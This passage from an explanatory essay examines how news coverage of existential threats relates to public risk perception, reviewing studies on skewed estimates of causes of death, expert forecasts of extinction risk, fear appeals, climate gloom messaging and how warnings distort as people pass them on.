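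The influence of news coverage on public concern probably depends on what people can observe for themselves. In 1978 Harold Zucker found that coverage had more influence on concern about subjects such as pollution and energy than on concern about unemployment and the cost of living, which people experience directly. Nobody can notice an approaching asteroid without astronomers and journalists, so coverage must come before public concern. People can judge climate change by the weather and by what their political leaders say, and inflation by their own shopping. Most existential threats resemble the asteroid until disaster strikes, so the media have more influence on concern about them than about most other subjects.

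### Do threats now accumulate?

Geiß's study of *The Times* suggests that existential threats increasingly overlap, even if it can look as though climate change took over from nuclear war and AI may take over from climate change. Over 235 years, major waves of crisis coverage occurred about four times a year on average, but they used to be more evenly spread. The two largest clusters on record fall within the past two decades. Geiß and his colleagues checked their results against four other newspapers, including *The Guardian* and *The Washington Evening Star*.

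Crisis stories can cluster even when the dangers themselves do not. Geiß also mentions competition for readers as a possible cause. But other measures also show coverage of different threats overlapping. Climate coverage reached its record in 2021, while the pandemic still dominated the news. In Bleich and Star's count for 2023, newspapers were linking all four threats in the study to the apocalypse at once.

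Climate coverage has fallen since 2021 as AI has become a larger story, which looks more like replacement, but the timing alone can't show that one caused the other. Climate coverage was already declining in 2022, before ChatGPT could have displaced it. To test for replacement, researchers would have to follow the same newsrooms over time and check whether their climate coverage fell most on the days with the most AI news, as opioid coverage did when COVID-19 arrived.

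Older threats also return to the news easily after others have replaced them. Nuclear war came back into the headlines in 2018 and 2022, and bird flu in 2024, each time after years of low coverage. Reporters could draw on existing experts, monitoring agencies and old films. They did not have to explain these dangers from the beginning, since most readers already knew what a mushroom cloud meant.

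## Whether coverage skews people's estimates of danger

Newspapers can cover a danger out of proportion to its death toll without leading readers to overestimate that toll. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested whether coverage misleads readers about ordinary causes of death, such as heart disease and homicide. They compare how often each cause appears in the news, how many people die of it, and how many people the public thinks die of it. Most existential threats have no deaths to count, so it is much harder to establish what an accurate estimate of the danger would be.

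### How far coverage departs from mortality

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares American deaths in 2023 with articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and the Fox News website. It examines 15 causes, which accounted for 76% of all deaths. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of the deaths from these causes and received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage. The three outlets made very similar choices about what to cover, despite their different politics.

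In 2023, terrorism's share of coverage in The New York Times was more than 18,000 times its share of deaths. That figure exaggerates the mismatch because it counts only the 16 people terrorists killed in the United States, while the article count included terrorism in foreign conflicts, according to Acisu (2025), who documented the method. Hamas attacked Israel that October, so much of the coverage probably concerned deaths outside the American total. The search terms for homicide included "killing" and "shooting", which would also find some war reports.

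No plausible correction would remove the gap for heart disease, which caused 29% of the deaths and received less than 3% of the Times's coverage. Acisu also repeated the searches on more than 200 American news sources. Cancer and COVID-19 received more coverage in those sources and terrorism slightly less, but the overall shares were similar to the Times's.

A 2025 study by Calvin Isch, a doctoral candidate at the University of Pennsylvania, covered a longer period. It used 823,406 articles from 1999 to 2020 on 14 causes of death, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease but 36 articles for every death from terrorism, so a death from terrorism received about 11,600 times as much coverage. Isch reports in *Death in the news* that there was one article for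 every three homicides.

Isch also tested whether newspapers write more about a danger when it kills more people. They do, but changes in deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage, so the decline in AIDS coverage while deaths were rising was not unusual.

These comparisons depend on what counts as a cause. A death certificate may list lung cancer when the underlying cause was smoking. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (2020) ranks underlying causes instead, and finds practically no correlation between deaths and media attention (−0.02). Tobacco caused nearly 16% of American deaths in 2017 but was mentioned less than any other cause in one of the two databases searched, about 169,000 times a year. Motor vehicles, which killed far fewer people, were mentioned about 982,000 times.

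News can be useful without covering causes of death in proportion to how many people they kill. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so, as Our World in Data points out, a headline about it would be the same every day. A murder may also raise questions about the police or the courts that a heart attack doesn't. And if editors allotted space according to last year's deaths, they wouldn't cover the risk of nuclear war until one had started.

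Average expected deaths might be a fairer standard for rare catastrophes. If an asteroid impact that kills a billion people happens once in 300,000 years, the long-run average is about 3,300 deaths a year, which would justify some coverage even though the actual number is zero in almost every year. But the calculation needs a probability, and nuclear war has no record comparable to the craters that scientists use to estimate how often asteroids hit.

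### The 1978 study

The best-known evidence that skewed coverage produces skewed beliefs comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), which reports a series of experiments on 41 causes of death. In one, 74 people recruited through a campus newspaper in Oregon estimated how many Americans died of each cause per year. To give people a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year and another that electrocution killed 1,000.

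The table shows some results for the group that received the car accident figure. The estimates are geometric means, a type of average that limits the influence of a few very large answers.

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate | Estimate compared with the typical answer for a cause that common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 1.97 times |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 1.82 times |
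| Flood | 205 | 863 | 1.77 times |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.65 times |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.10 times |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.34 times |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.54 times |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.49 times |

People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, a pattern Lichtenstein and colleagues called the primary bias. This bias may have nothing to do with the news, since people who are unsure of a number may avoid extreme answers. To find errors specific to particular causes, the researchers fitted a curve to all the estimates, which gave the typical answer for a cause of any given frequency. The last column compares each estimate with that curve.

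Participants underestimated the number of Americans killed by homicide by more than half. But their estimate was twice what they typically gave for a cause of death that common, so the researchers counted homicide as overestimated. The popular summary of the study, that people overestimate homicide and underestimate diabetes, is true of homicide only in this relative sense.

Lichtenstein and colleagues then went through half a year of issues of the local newspaper, the Eugene *Register-Guard*. It had reported 278 deaths from homicide, 29 from suicide, and none from diabetes or breast cancer, although suicide was more common than homicide nationally. Causes that appeared often in the newspaper also tended to lie above the curve. The researchers suggested that uneven coverage was partly responsible, and that sensational deaths were also easier to remember or imagine. They thought people were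 relying on the availability heuristic.

The researchers also considered people's own experience. Students probably knew few people who had died of a stroke, and ratings of how many deaths people had known personally predicted the estimates well. The researchers told some participants that publicity and vividness could mislead them and asked them to allow for this, but their answers were no better than a control group's.

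Later writers were less cautious. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman concluded in 2011 that "estimates of causes of death are warped by media coverage", and many textbooks present the study similarly.

### Testing the conclusion again

Lichtenstein and colleagues noticed that the causes of death people overestimated were mostly sensational, but they did not statistically test the difference between dramatic and undramatic causes. Pachur (2024) did this in *The perception of dramatic risks*. Pachur searched 816 articles and found only two later studies that had measured both media coverage and people's estimates for the same causes, one with 45 people in Germany and one with 85 in Switzerland. Based on statements in the original research, Pachur classed 22 causes as dramatic, including homicide, tornadoes and several cancers, and 17 as undramatic. Another 250 people rated how dramatic each cause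 seemed.

The analysis used ranks because a few causes kill far more people than the rest. Causes are ranked from least to most common, starting at 1, and each cause's relative rank is (rank − 1)/(number of causes − 1). The least common cause therefore scores 0 and the most common scores 1. With five causes, the scores would be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

| Cause | Actual deaths | News coverage | People's estimates | Distortion in news | Distortion in estimates |
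|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Homicide | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| Diabetes | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Stroke | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Heart disease | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 |

Homicide is the second least common cause here, so its actual score is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25. It receives the most coverage, which gives it a coverage score of 1 and a news distortion of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75. People rank it third, a score of 0.5, so the distortion in their estimates is 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25. In this example, the news heavily over-reports both lightning and homicide, but people rank lightning correctly and homicide only one position too high.

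Pachur then used Bayes factors to compare two statistical models, one in which drama affected the distortion and one in which it did not. A factor of 8 means the observed results are eight times as probable under the model with drama as under the model without it, and a factor of 0.2 means they are five times as probable under the model without it. On the paper's scale, a factor of 1 to 3 is inconclusive, 3 to 10 is moderate evidence that drama has an effect, 10 to 30 is strong evidence, and anything higher is very strong. The scale is reversed for factors below 1, so 1/3 to 1/10 is moderate evidence that drama has no effect.

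| Sample | People | Bayes factor for drama affecting coverage | Bayes factor for drama affecting estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 74 | 747 | 8.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 45 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 85 | 15,941 | 0.22 |
| All three | 204 | 2,430 | 0.14 |

The media over-reported dramatic causes in all three countries. The evidence for this in Germany was weak when Pachur divided the causes into two groups, but very strong, with a factor of 62, when the model used drama ratings. People overestimated dramatic causes only in the original American sample. There was moderate evidence that people in Germany and Switzerland did not.

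Pachur also examined whether causes with more coverage received higher estimates, after allowing for how common they were. Across the three samples the Bayes factor was 0.17, so the results were about six times as probable if coverage made no difference as if it did. Pachur calls this strong evidence against a link, but it is only moderate on the paper's own scale. The evidence that people drew on deaths among their family, friends and acquaintances was much stronger, with a Bayes factor of 120.

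*How Do People Judge Risks*, the paper by Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann that supplied the Swiss data, explains how this might work. Someone who wonders whether leukaemia or suicide kills more people tries to recall cases among people they know, and chooses the cause with more of them. This method is reasonable because common causes of death usually affect more of the people one knows. In all three samples, the number of cases in people's personal circles matched the true order of the causes better than media coverage did, although in Germany the difference was small. People may remember the murders they have read about and still realise that newspapers are a poor guide to how common murder is.

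### How much the new analysis settles

The small number of causes limits the evidence as much as the small samples do. With about 40 causes, a few unusual ones can change the result, and using the same list in each country repeats any peculiarity in it. Pachur partly addressed this in an appendix by adding eight datasets that had estimates but no measure of coverage. None of the eight gave more than weak evidence that people overestimate dramatic causes, but the combined Bayes factors for all 11 datasets (0.40 and 0.67, depending on how drama was measured) were inconclusive.

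The combined estimate in the appendix was also slightly above zero. Drama seems to have affected people's estimates of danger about a fifth to a quarter as much as it affected coverage. It is therefore safer to conclude that people resist most of the distortion in the news than all of it.

Ranks also don't show the size of an error. If homicide kills 20,000 people a year and the cause ranked just above it kills 200,000, someone could put homicide deaths at 150,000 and still rank the two correctly. Pachur acknowledges this limitation but notes that the method did detect a difference in the American data.

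Jeffrey Friedman's *Priorities for Preventive Action* provides a much larger test. Friedman, a political scientist, surveyed 3,000 Americans in the summer of 2017 about 100 dangers, from hernias to nuclear war. Participants saw two dangers at a time and, in one part of the survey, chose the one they thought killed more people. They were right 72% of the time. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 with actual deaths and 0.48 with mentions in American newspapers.

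People's accuracy averaged 72% for the most heavily covered tenth of the list, the same as for the whole list. Friedman reasoned that they would have been least accurate about the most heavily covered dangers if heavy coverage misled them. Accuracy was 65% for comparisons involving terrorism and 88% for those involving cancer. People were most accurate about solar flares, which received the least coverage. They may have assumed that something they had hardly heard of could not be killing many people.

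But this test measures how often people are wrong, and not whether they lean towards whatever is in the news. Coverage can push the estimate for cancer upwards without causing a mistake, because cancer really is near the top. Friedman's own correlations allow a more direct check. Deaths and newspaper mentions had a correlation of only 0.22 with each other. If all three correlations use the same scales, a standard formula gives the link between coverage and perceived deaths among dangers that kill equally many people:

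(0.48 − 0.82 × 0.22) / √((1 − 0.82²)(1 − 0.22²)) ≈ 0.54

This is a substantial link, and some of the rankings fit it. Homicide ranked 28th in actual deaths, but people placed it 9th. Terrorism ranked 73rd, and people placed it 51st. Air pollution ranked 6th, and people placed it 63rd. The correlation suggests that media attention and people's estimates are related, but it doesn't prove that newspapers caused these errors, since violent deaths may impress journalists and the public for the same reasons.

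British evidence is also ambiguous. *Perceptions of control over different causes of death* reports that people underestimated deaths from cancer and cardiovascular disease and overestimated those from injuries, infections, drugs and alcohol. The researchers suggest that media coverage could be responsible. But the same result would appear if people gave middling estimates for every cause, as the primary bias described in 1978 implies.

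The most important distinction is between how common people think a danger is and how much they worry about it. In Friedman's survey, the ranking for worry correlated more strongly with newspaper mentions (0.59) than with actual deaths (0.37). Pachur and colleagues likewise found that feelings of dread mattered more when people judged how risky something was than when they judged how many people it killed. Pachur limits the claim of "unbiased minds" to judgments of frequency and accepts that the media may still influence how concerned people are.

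### Diseases with familiar names

One experiment shows how coverage might affect one kind of judgment without affecting another. In *Medicine in the Popular Press*, Young, Norman and Humphreys (2008) chose five infectious diseases that were prominent in North American newspapers and magazines: anthrax, SARS, West Nile virus, Lyme disease and avian flu. They paired each with a rarely covered disease that had similar symptoms, transmission and fatality. For instance, they paired Lyme disease with human babesiosis, which ticks also spread.

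Fifty-two psychology students rated the seriousness of each disease from 1 to 10 and estimated how many out of 1,000 people their own age would catch it in the next year. The familiar diseases averaged 7.8 for seriousness and the unfamiliar ones 6.7, but the estimates of frequency hardly differed, at 25.2 per 1,000 for the familiar diseases and 25.7 for the unfamiliar ones. Forty-three medical students answered similarly, though their estimates of frequency were much lower.

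To check whether the familiar diseases really were worse, Young and colleagues gave 12 graduate students descriptions of each pair without the names. These students chose the rarely covered disease as the worse one 78% of the time. Among the psychology students, the gap in perceived seriousness shrank but didn't disappear when facts about symptoms and deaths appeared beside the name.

The estimates of frequency were equal, but they weren't accurate. The psychology students overestimated every disease on the list, whether or not it had been in the news. For example, they thought that about 45 in 1,000 people their age would catch West Nile virus in a year. Canada had recorded 224 cases in 2005, or fewer than one per 100,000 people. Many infections cause no symptoms and go unrecorded, but that can't account for such a difference.

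The experiment also does not show that coverage caused the difference in seriousness, because Young and colleagues relied on existing coverage and did not vary how much people saw. A name like "tularemia" may sound less serious partly because it is unfamiliar. Still, it is probably unfamiliar because the disease gets little coverage, and the result fits the surveys of mortality well. Publicity seems to affect how bad people think a danger is more than how common they think it is.

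### Dangers nobody has experienced

People can judge how common strokes are by thinking of relatives who have had one, but nobody can check news about asteroid impacts against personal experience. If such experience protects people's estimates from skewed coverage, the protection should be weakest for existential threats. In 1978, Lichtenstein and colleagues likewise suspected that the biases they had found might be even stronger for hazards without adequate statistics, such as nuclear waste, though they had no data on this.

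Friedman's survey included six of these threats. The table gives their places among the 100 dangers, where 1 is the highest.

| Threat | Perceived deaths | Worry | Perceived potential for disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 98 | 7 | 5 |
| Pandemics | 82 | 23 | 22 |
| Climate change | 89 | 46 | 61 |
| Artificial intelligence | 96 | 90 | 97 |
| Asteroid collision | 99 | 95 | 85 |
| Volcanic eruptions | 97 | 99 | 96 |

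Despite decades of films and news about nuclear war, people in the survey placed it near the bottom for American deaths. They placed it near the top for worry, and both answers are reasonable. But it is easy to know that nuclear war kills nobody at present. The survey didn't ask how likely people thought a war was, which is the estimate that coverage would be most likely to distort.

The low rankings of AI and volcanoes are also hard to call mistakes. The survey took place more than five years before ChatGPT appeared, when few people had reason to think of AI as a danger. Volcanic eruptions kill very few Americans in an ordinary year, so a participant thinking of lava in Hawaii could reasonably rank them 99th for worry, though that ranking might not be reasonable for someone thinking of a volcanic winter.

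### Comparing attention with experts' estimates

Without death counts, the usual standard is expert opinion. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave widely cited estimates of the chance, within a century, of an existential catastrophe, which he defines as human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts, many of them specialists in particular threats, and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. They debated in teams for several months and estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100. The table shows their median estimates for human extinction beside Ord's figures.

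| Threat | Ord | Tournament experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | about 3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| All causes | about 17% | 6% | 1% |

Media attention doesn't closely match Ord's estimates of existential risk. Climate change was the most common threat in Bleich and Star's count of apocalyptic articles for two decades, but Ord put its risk at 0.1%, a hundredth of his estimate for AI. The best-known pandemic films, *Outbreak* and *Contagion*, are about natural viruses, but Ord considered engineered pandemics hundreds of times more dangerous to humanity's future than natural ones. He also rated supervolcanoes a hundred times more dangerous than asteroids and comets, although asteroids had the bigger films.

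This doesn't show that newspapers chose badly. Climate change is worth covering even if it doesn't end civilisation, because it can kill large numbers of people and flood cities. Ord's figures are also rough personal judgments, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

The tournament gives more reason for caution. The experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and 100 times theirs for engineered pandemics. The organisers paid participants to argue well and predict accurately, yet months of debate hardly brought the two groups' estimates closer. A newspaper that wanted to match its coverage to the real danger from engineered pandemics would first have to decide which group to believe.

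Ordinary people's estimates of these risks are even less stable. In a related survey, they put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 5% when they answered in percentages. When the researchers asked for odds instead and gave examples of very unlikely events, the typical answer fell to around one in 15 million. Since the answers depended so much on how the question was asked, few people can have had a firm belief about the risk. Some of those who answered 5% probably just meant that extinction was unlikely.

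This makes it hard to say whether the public overestimates the risk of nuclear war. In Lytle and Karl's 2018 survey, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetime at about 44% on average. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 4% chance, and experts an 8% chance, that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a single bomb could affect many people without killing a tenth of humanity. The gap is still large, though some of it may come from people who answered 50 because they had no idea.

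In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for the tournament's short-term predictions. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both badly underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. The more accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than the others, so the scores don't show whose long-term estimates to trust. The error about AI suggests that forecasters expected dangerous capabilities to arrive later than they will, but a forecaster could misjudge the speed of progress and still be right that AI won't kill everyone.

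### When the disaster does not happen

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, people often conclude that the media exaggerated the danger. But someone may have prevented the disaster, it may always have been unlikely but serious enough to justify a warning, or people may have been lucky.

The protection of the ozone layer is a good example of prevention. In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists warned that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying this layer of gas, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Scientists can be confident that the agreement worked because they have measured the decline of these chemicals in the air.

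The "millennium bug" is harder to judge. Many computers stored years as two digits, and experts warned that they would fail when 1999 became 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Some countries that had spent much less also had few problems, which suggests that part of the effort was unnecessary. But those countries used foreign software that others had already repaired.

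The role of luck is clearest in the case of nuclear war. On 26 September 1983, eight weeks before *The Day After* aired, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm and reported it as one. The public did not learn of this until the 1990s, so newspapers in 1983 could not have covered some of the best evidence about the size of the danger. Anyone who judged their warnings by the peaceful end of the Cold War would have missed it too.

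A long period without a disaster provides some evidence about the risk, but often less than people assume. The table shows the probability of going 80 years without a nuclear war at three possible yearly risks.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 80 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 5% | 1.7% |

Eighty years without nuclear war would be very surprising if the yearly risk were 5%, so that estimate is probably too high. But the record barely helps us choose between a yearly risk of 0.1% and one of 1%. Its probability is 92% under the lower figure and 45% under the higher, a Bayes factor of about 2, which would be inconclusive on Pachur's scale. Yet over the next 80 years, the chance of nuclear war would be 8% under the lower figure and 55% under the higher. The true risk also changes from year to year, which makes the record even harder to interpret.

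The record is even less informative about a danger that would kill everyone, because anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived so far, however great the risk was.

Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by scoring many predictions together. If someone gives a 10% chance to each of 100 separate events, about 10 of them should happen. One event proves little, since a 10% forecast is compatible with either outcome. Meteorologists can score their warnings this way because storms are common, but nobody has enough cases to score forecasts of nuclear war.

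A critic can instead ask whether a warning was reasonable given what people knew at the time. Neustadt and Fineberg judged the 1976 swine flu programme this way, and did not blame officials just because the pandemic never came. By the same test, Marsden's 1998 warning about asteroid 1997 XF11 was a mistake when he issued it, while the 2025 warning about 2024 YR4 was justified even though the asteroid was going to miss.

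## What frightening presentation does to worry and action

People tend to worry more about dangers that get more coverage, but it also matters whether the coverage is calm or suggests that catastrophe is near. Psychologists have tested frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly to learn whether they get people to look after their teeth, stop smoking or drive safely. Very few of these experiments concern anything that could end civilisation.

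### The same facts in two frames

Suppose two newspapers report Cassidy and Mani's estimate of the chance of a very large volcanic eruption:

- *Neutral frame:* Researchers put the chance of a magnitude-7 eruption this century at one in six. The last one, Tambora in 1815, killed about 100,000 people, and crops failed in Europe and New England the next year.
- *Disaster frame:* A hundred thousand people dead. Crops failing in Europe and New England. Tambora did this in 1815, and researchers put the chance of another magnitude-7 eruption this century at one in six.

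The facts are the same, but readers of the second version picture the catastrophe before they learn that it probably won't happen this century. Real disaster framing usually changes the information too. An editor might add a photograph of a buried town, or replace the odds with "any day now". Readers may then worry more simply because the article implies a higher risk.

To isolate the effect of the frame, researchers have to assign each reader to a version at random and keep everything else the same, including the facts, the odds, the length, the source and any advice about what to do. They also need a group that reads nothing about volcanoes, so they can tell whether the disaster version raised worry or the neutral version lowered it.

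Few experiments meet all these conditions. In *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation*, published in August 2026, about 490 people read media text that emphasised either the risks or the benefits of generative AI in health advice. Those who read about risks thought the technology much riskier. Which text people read explained about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk that was not explained by the experiment's other features. But an article about risks differs from one about benefits in content as well as tone, so the result doesn't show what tone does by itself.

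### Why fear might lead to action or avoidance

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students mildly, moderately or very frightening talks about tooth decay. The most frightening talk worried the students most but changed their habits least. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the reactions Janis and Feshbach identified: some people stop paying attention, some turn on the speaker and reject the argument, and some forget the message or play down the threat.

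Later psychologists tried to explain why fear sometimes works anyway. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* traces these theories to Kim Witte's "extended parallel process model" of 1992, which *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes as one of the most widely applied. According to Witte, people respond to a frightening message in steps:

1. They judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message.
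2. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out.
3. If they think it would work and they could do it, they try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Otherwise they try to control their fear, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or getting angry with whoever raised it.

On this theory, existential threats should produce a lot of avoidance. Someone frightened of measles can get a vaccine that afternoon. Carl Sagan suggested in 1983 that readers of *Parade* write to the president about nuclear war, but a frightened reader may reasonably doubt that a letter will help.

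### What the fear experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles on messages designed to frighten people into following advice, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. For each sample, the researchers averaged whichever measures of attitudes, intentions and behaviour the original study had used. They expressed the effect in standard deviations.

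| Messages | Samples | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| All | 248 | 0.29 |
| Told people that the action works or that they can do it | 92 | 0.43 |
| Did not | 154 | 0.21 |
| Recommended something people do once | 82 | 0.43 |
| Recommended something people must repeat | 166 | 0.21 |

An effect of 0.29 is modest. It means that the attitudes, intentions and behaviour of the average person who saw the frightening message were more in line with its advice than those of about 61% of the comparison group. The effect on fear itself was over three times as large, at about 1.00 in the 71 samples that measured it.

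The results support part of Witte's theory. Messages worked better when they included reassurance about the action, but on average they still worked without it. However, the comparison is mostly between different studies, and the messages with reassurance may also have recommended easier actions. Very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones, with a difference of −0.05. This does not support the idea that too much fear backfires, but the estimate comes from only 21 samples and has a plausible range of −0.34 to 0.24.

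Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire on average, but effects in individual samples ranged from −1.57, among smokers in a 1966 study, to 3.01. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a later study in which Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of sick children to encourage vaccination, but the pictures strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

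There is also less evidence on what people do than on what they say. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies recorded whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference.

The bigger problem in applying Tannenbaum and colleagues' results to films and news about existential threats is the choice of topics. Half of the 248 samples they combined concerned disease prevention, smoking, or HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. Only 13 concerned the environment or society, and the average effect in those was 0.24. Most of the comparisons also tested a frightening message against no message or a much milder one, so they don't separate the effect of the frame from the effect of the information.

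Fredric Powell's 1965 experiment on shelters against nuclear attack is one of the closest tests of how people respond to frightening messages about an existential threat. Men who heard a frightening message about danger to their families became more favourable to the advice (0.84). They became less favourable when the message was about danger to themselves (−0.52), and their views hardly changed when it was about danger to the nation (0.01). Each figure comes from fewer than 30 men, so chance could account for much of the difference. But news about existential threats usually describes danger to whole nations, as did the message that had almost no effect in this experiment.

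### A gloomy climate message in 63 countries

A much larger test used climate change, a threat that does resemble those in disaster films. For *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues collected usable answers from 59,440 people in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. They randomly assigned each person to one of 11 activities meant to encourage climate action, or to a control group that read a passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations*.

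In the gloomy version, people rated their emotions about climate change before and after reading an illustrated text based on David Wallace-Wells's magazine article. The text included a warning that readers who feared only melting glaciers and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible".

Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs and policy views, and said whether they would share a post about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they could plant up to eight real trees by doing a tedious task. For each tree, they had to search a page of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit.

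| Outcome | Effect of the gloomy message, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | Somewhere between no clear change and a gain of 2.3 points, the best result for any message |
| Support for climate policies (0–100) | No clear fall on average and a gain of at most 2.6 points, the best result for any message; support fell among people with low to moderate initial belief |
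| Willingness to share the post | Up 12.1%, the largest gain for any message |
| Trees planted | Fewer |

The gloomy message therefore made people more willing to share information but less willing to do a laborious task. It even increased sharing among people who doubted climate change, whose support for climate policy fell. Gloom would have looked like the best approach or a harmful one depending on whether the experiment measured only sharing or only the tree task.

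Helplessness could explain the drop in tree planting, since planting a few trees may seem pointless to someone who has just read about the collapse of civilisation. Boredom is a simpler possible explanation, because the messages that reduced planting also took the longest, and people may have been willing to spend only so much time on a survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five messages appeared to increase planting, but the gloomy one did not.

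Another possibility is that people who had offered to share the post felt they had done their part. Vlasceanu and colleagues doubt this, because people who were willing to share planted more trees in every group. That is weak evidence, since people who care about the climate tend to do more of both. Agreeing to share could still have led them to plant slightly fewer trees than they would have otherwise.

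The control group read nothing about the climate, so the experiment tested the effect of a gloomy message as a whole and did not compare a gloomy tone with a calm one. Average belief was also already about 86 out of 100, which left little room for any message to raise it. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about confident advice on tone. In a linked study, researchers in the field tried to predict how each message would affect tree planting among Americans, and they did no better than simple rules such as assuming that no message would work.

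A 2025 study gives some support to the idea that people need to believe action will help. Danielle Goldwert, Vlasceanu and others tested 17 approaches on more than 31,000 Americans, measuring their willingness to campaign, contact politicians or give money. The most consistently effective approach emphasised what people could achieve together and how good it would feel to take part.

### What happens when people pass a warning on

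Many people hear about a danger from someone else who saw it in the news. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) imitated this with 15 chains of 7 to 12 people, and analysed up to the first ten people in each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety was in dispute. That person then discussed triclosan with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on.

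Most of the information disappeared. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, and only three reached the end, all of them distorted. People along the way added seven new ones, two of which survived. The chains also diverged, and by the tenth person one was about Greenpeace protests, another about breastfeeding and another about environmental damage.

Warnings survived better than reassurances. On the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data, about 24% of the negative statements remained by the tenth person, but only 11% of the positive ones. A message that started with equal numbers of each would have lost most of both by then, but more than two-thirds of what remained would be negative.

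People also tilted the message towards their own views. Those who thought triclosan dangerous tended to drop the reassuring parts, and those who didn't tended to drop the alarming ones. The correlation was weak (+0.25), but the bias could matter over many retellings. In a computer simulation, each simulated person moved their opinion halfway towards the message they heard, then adjusted the message to fit their opinion before passing it on. After 50 retellings, the message was usually either strongly alarming or strongly reassuring, depending mostly on the group's initial views, so conversation can calm people as well as frighten them.

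Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether people pass on a larger share of negative information about risks they dread more. Participants passed written messages along chains, seven about nuclear energy and seven about food additives, which people dreaded less. The first person in each chain read about 1,500 words containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Across the chains, 74% of the statements people passed on about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% for food additives.

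Negativity rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the others, and Jagiello and Hills conclude that messages about dreaded subjects become negative faster. Their figures don't establish this, because they found no significant difference when they directly compared the change along the chain between the two subjects. The nuclear messages were more negative overall, but that doesn't show that they became negative faster. People had also heard plenty about nuclear power before the experiment, including the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

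Jagiello and Hills then tried to correct the drift. They split each chain after the fifth person. In one branch, the sixth person read only the fifth person's message. In the other, the sixth person also read the original balanced articles.

The articles improved accuracy. In the branch that had them, distortion was 20%, compared with 61% in the other, and the sixth person added much more new information. But in the nuclear chains, messages from people who had read the articles were still significantly more negative than those at the start, and not significantly less negative than those in the other branch. People had apparently picked out the bad news from a balanced source. With only seven people in each branch, though, this comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

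In experiments with a different design, reassurances sometimes spread more than warnings. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, people in a network could send their neighbours a "safe" or a "danger" signal while a simulated disaster might be approaching. Safe signals spread faster, so false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* found that when a disaster was coming, false reassurances spread further than true warnings in the first round, but the reverse was true in later rounds, after people had gained experience.

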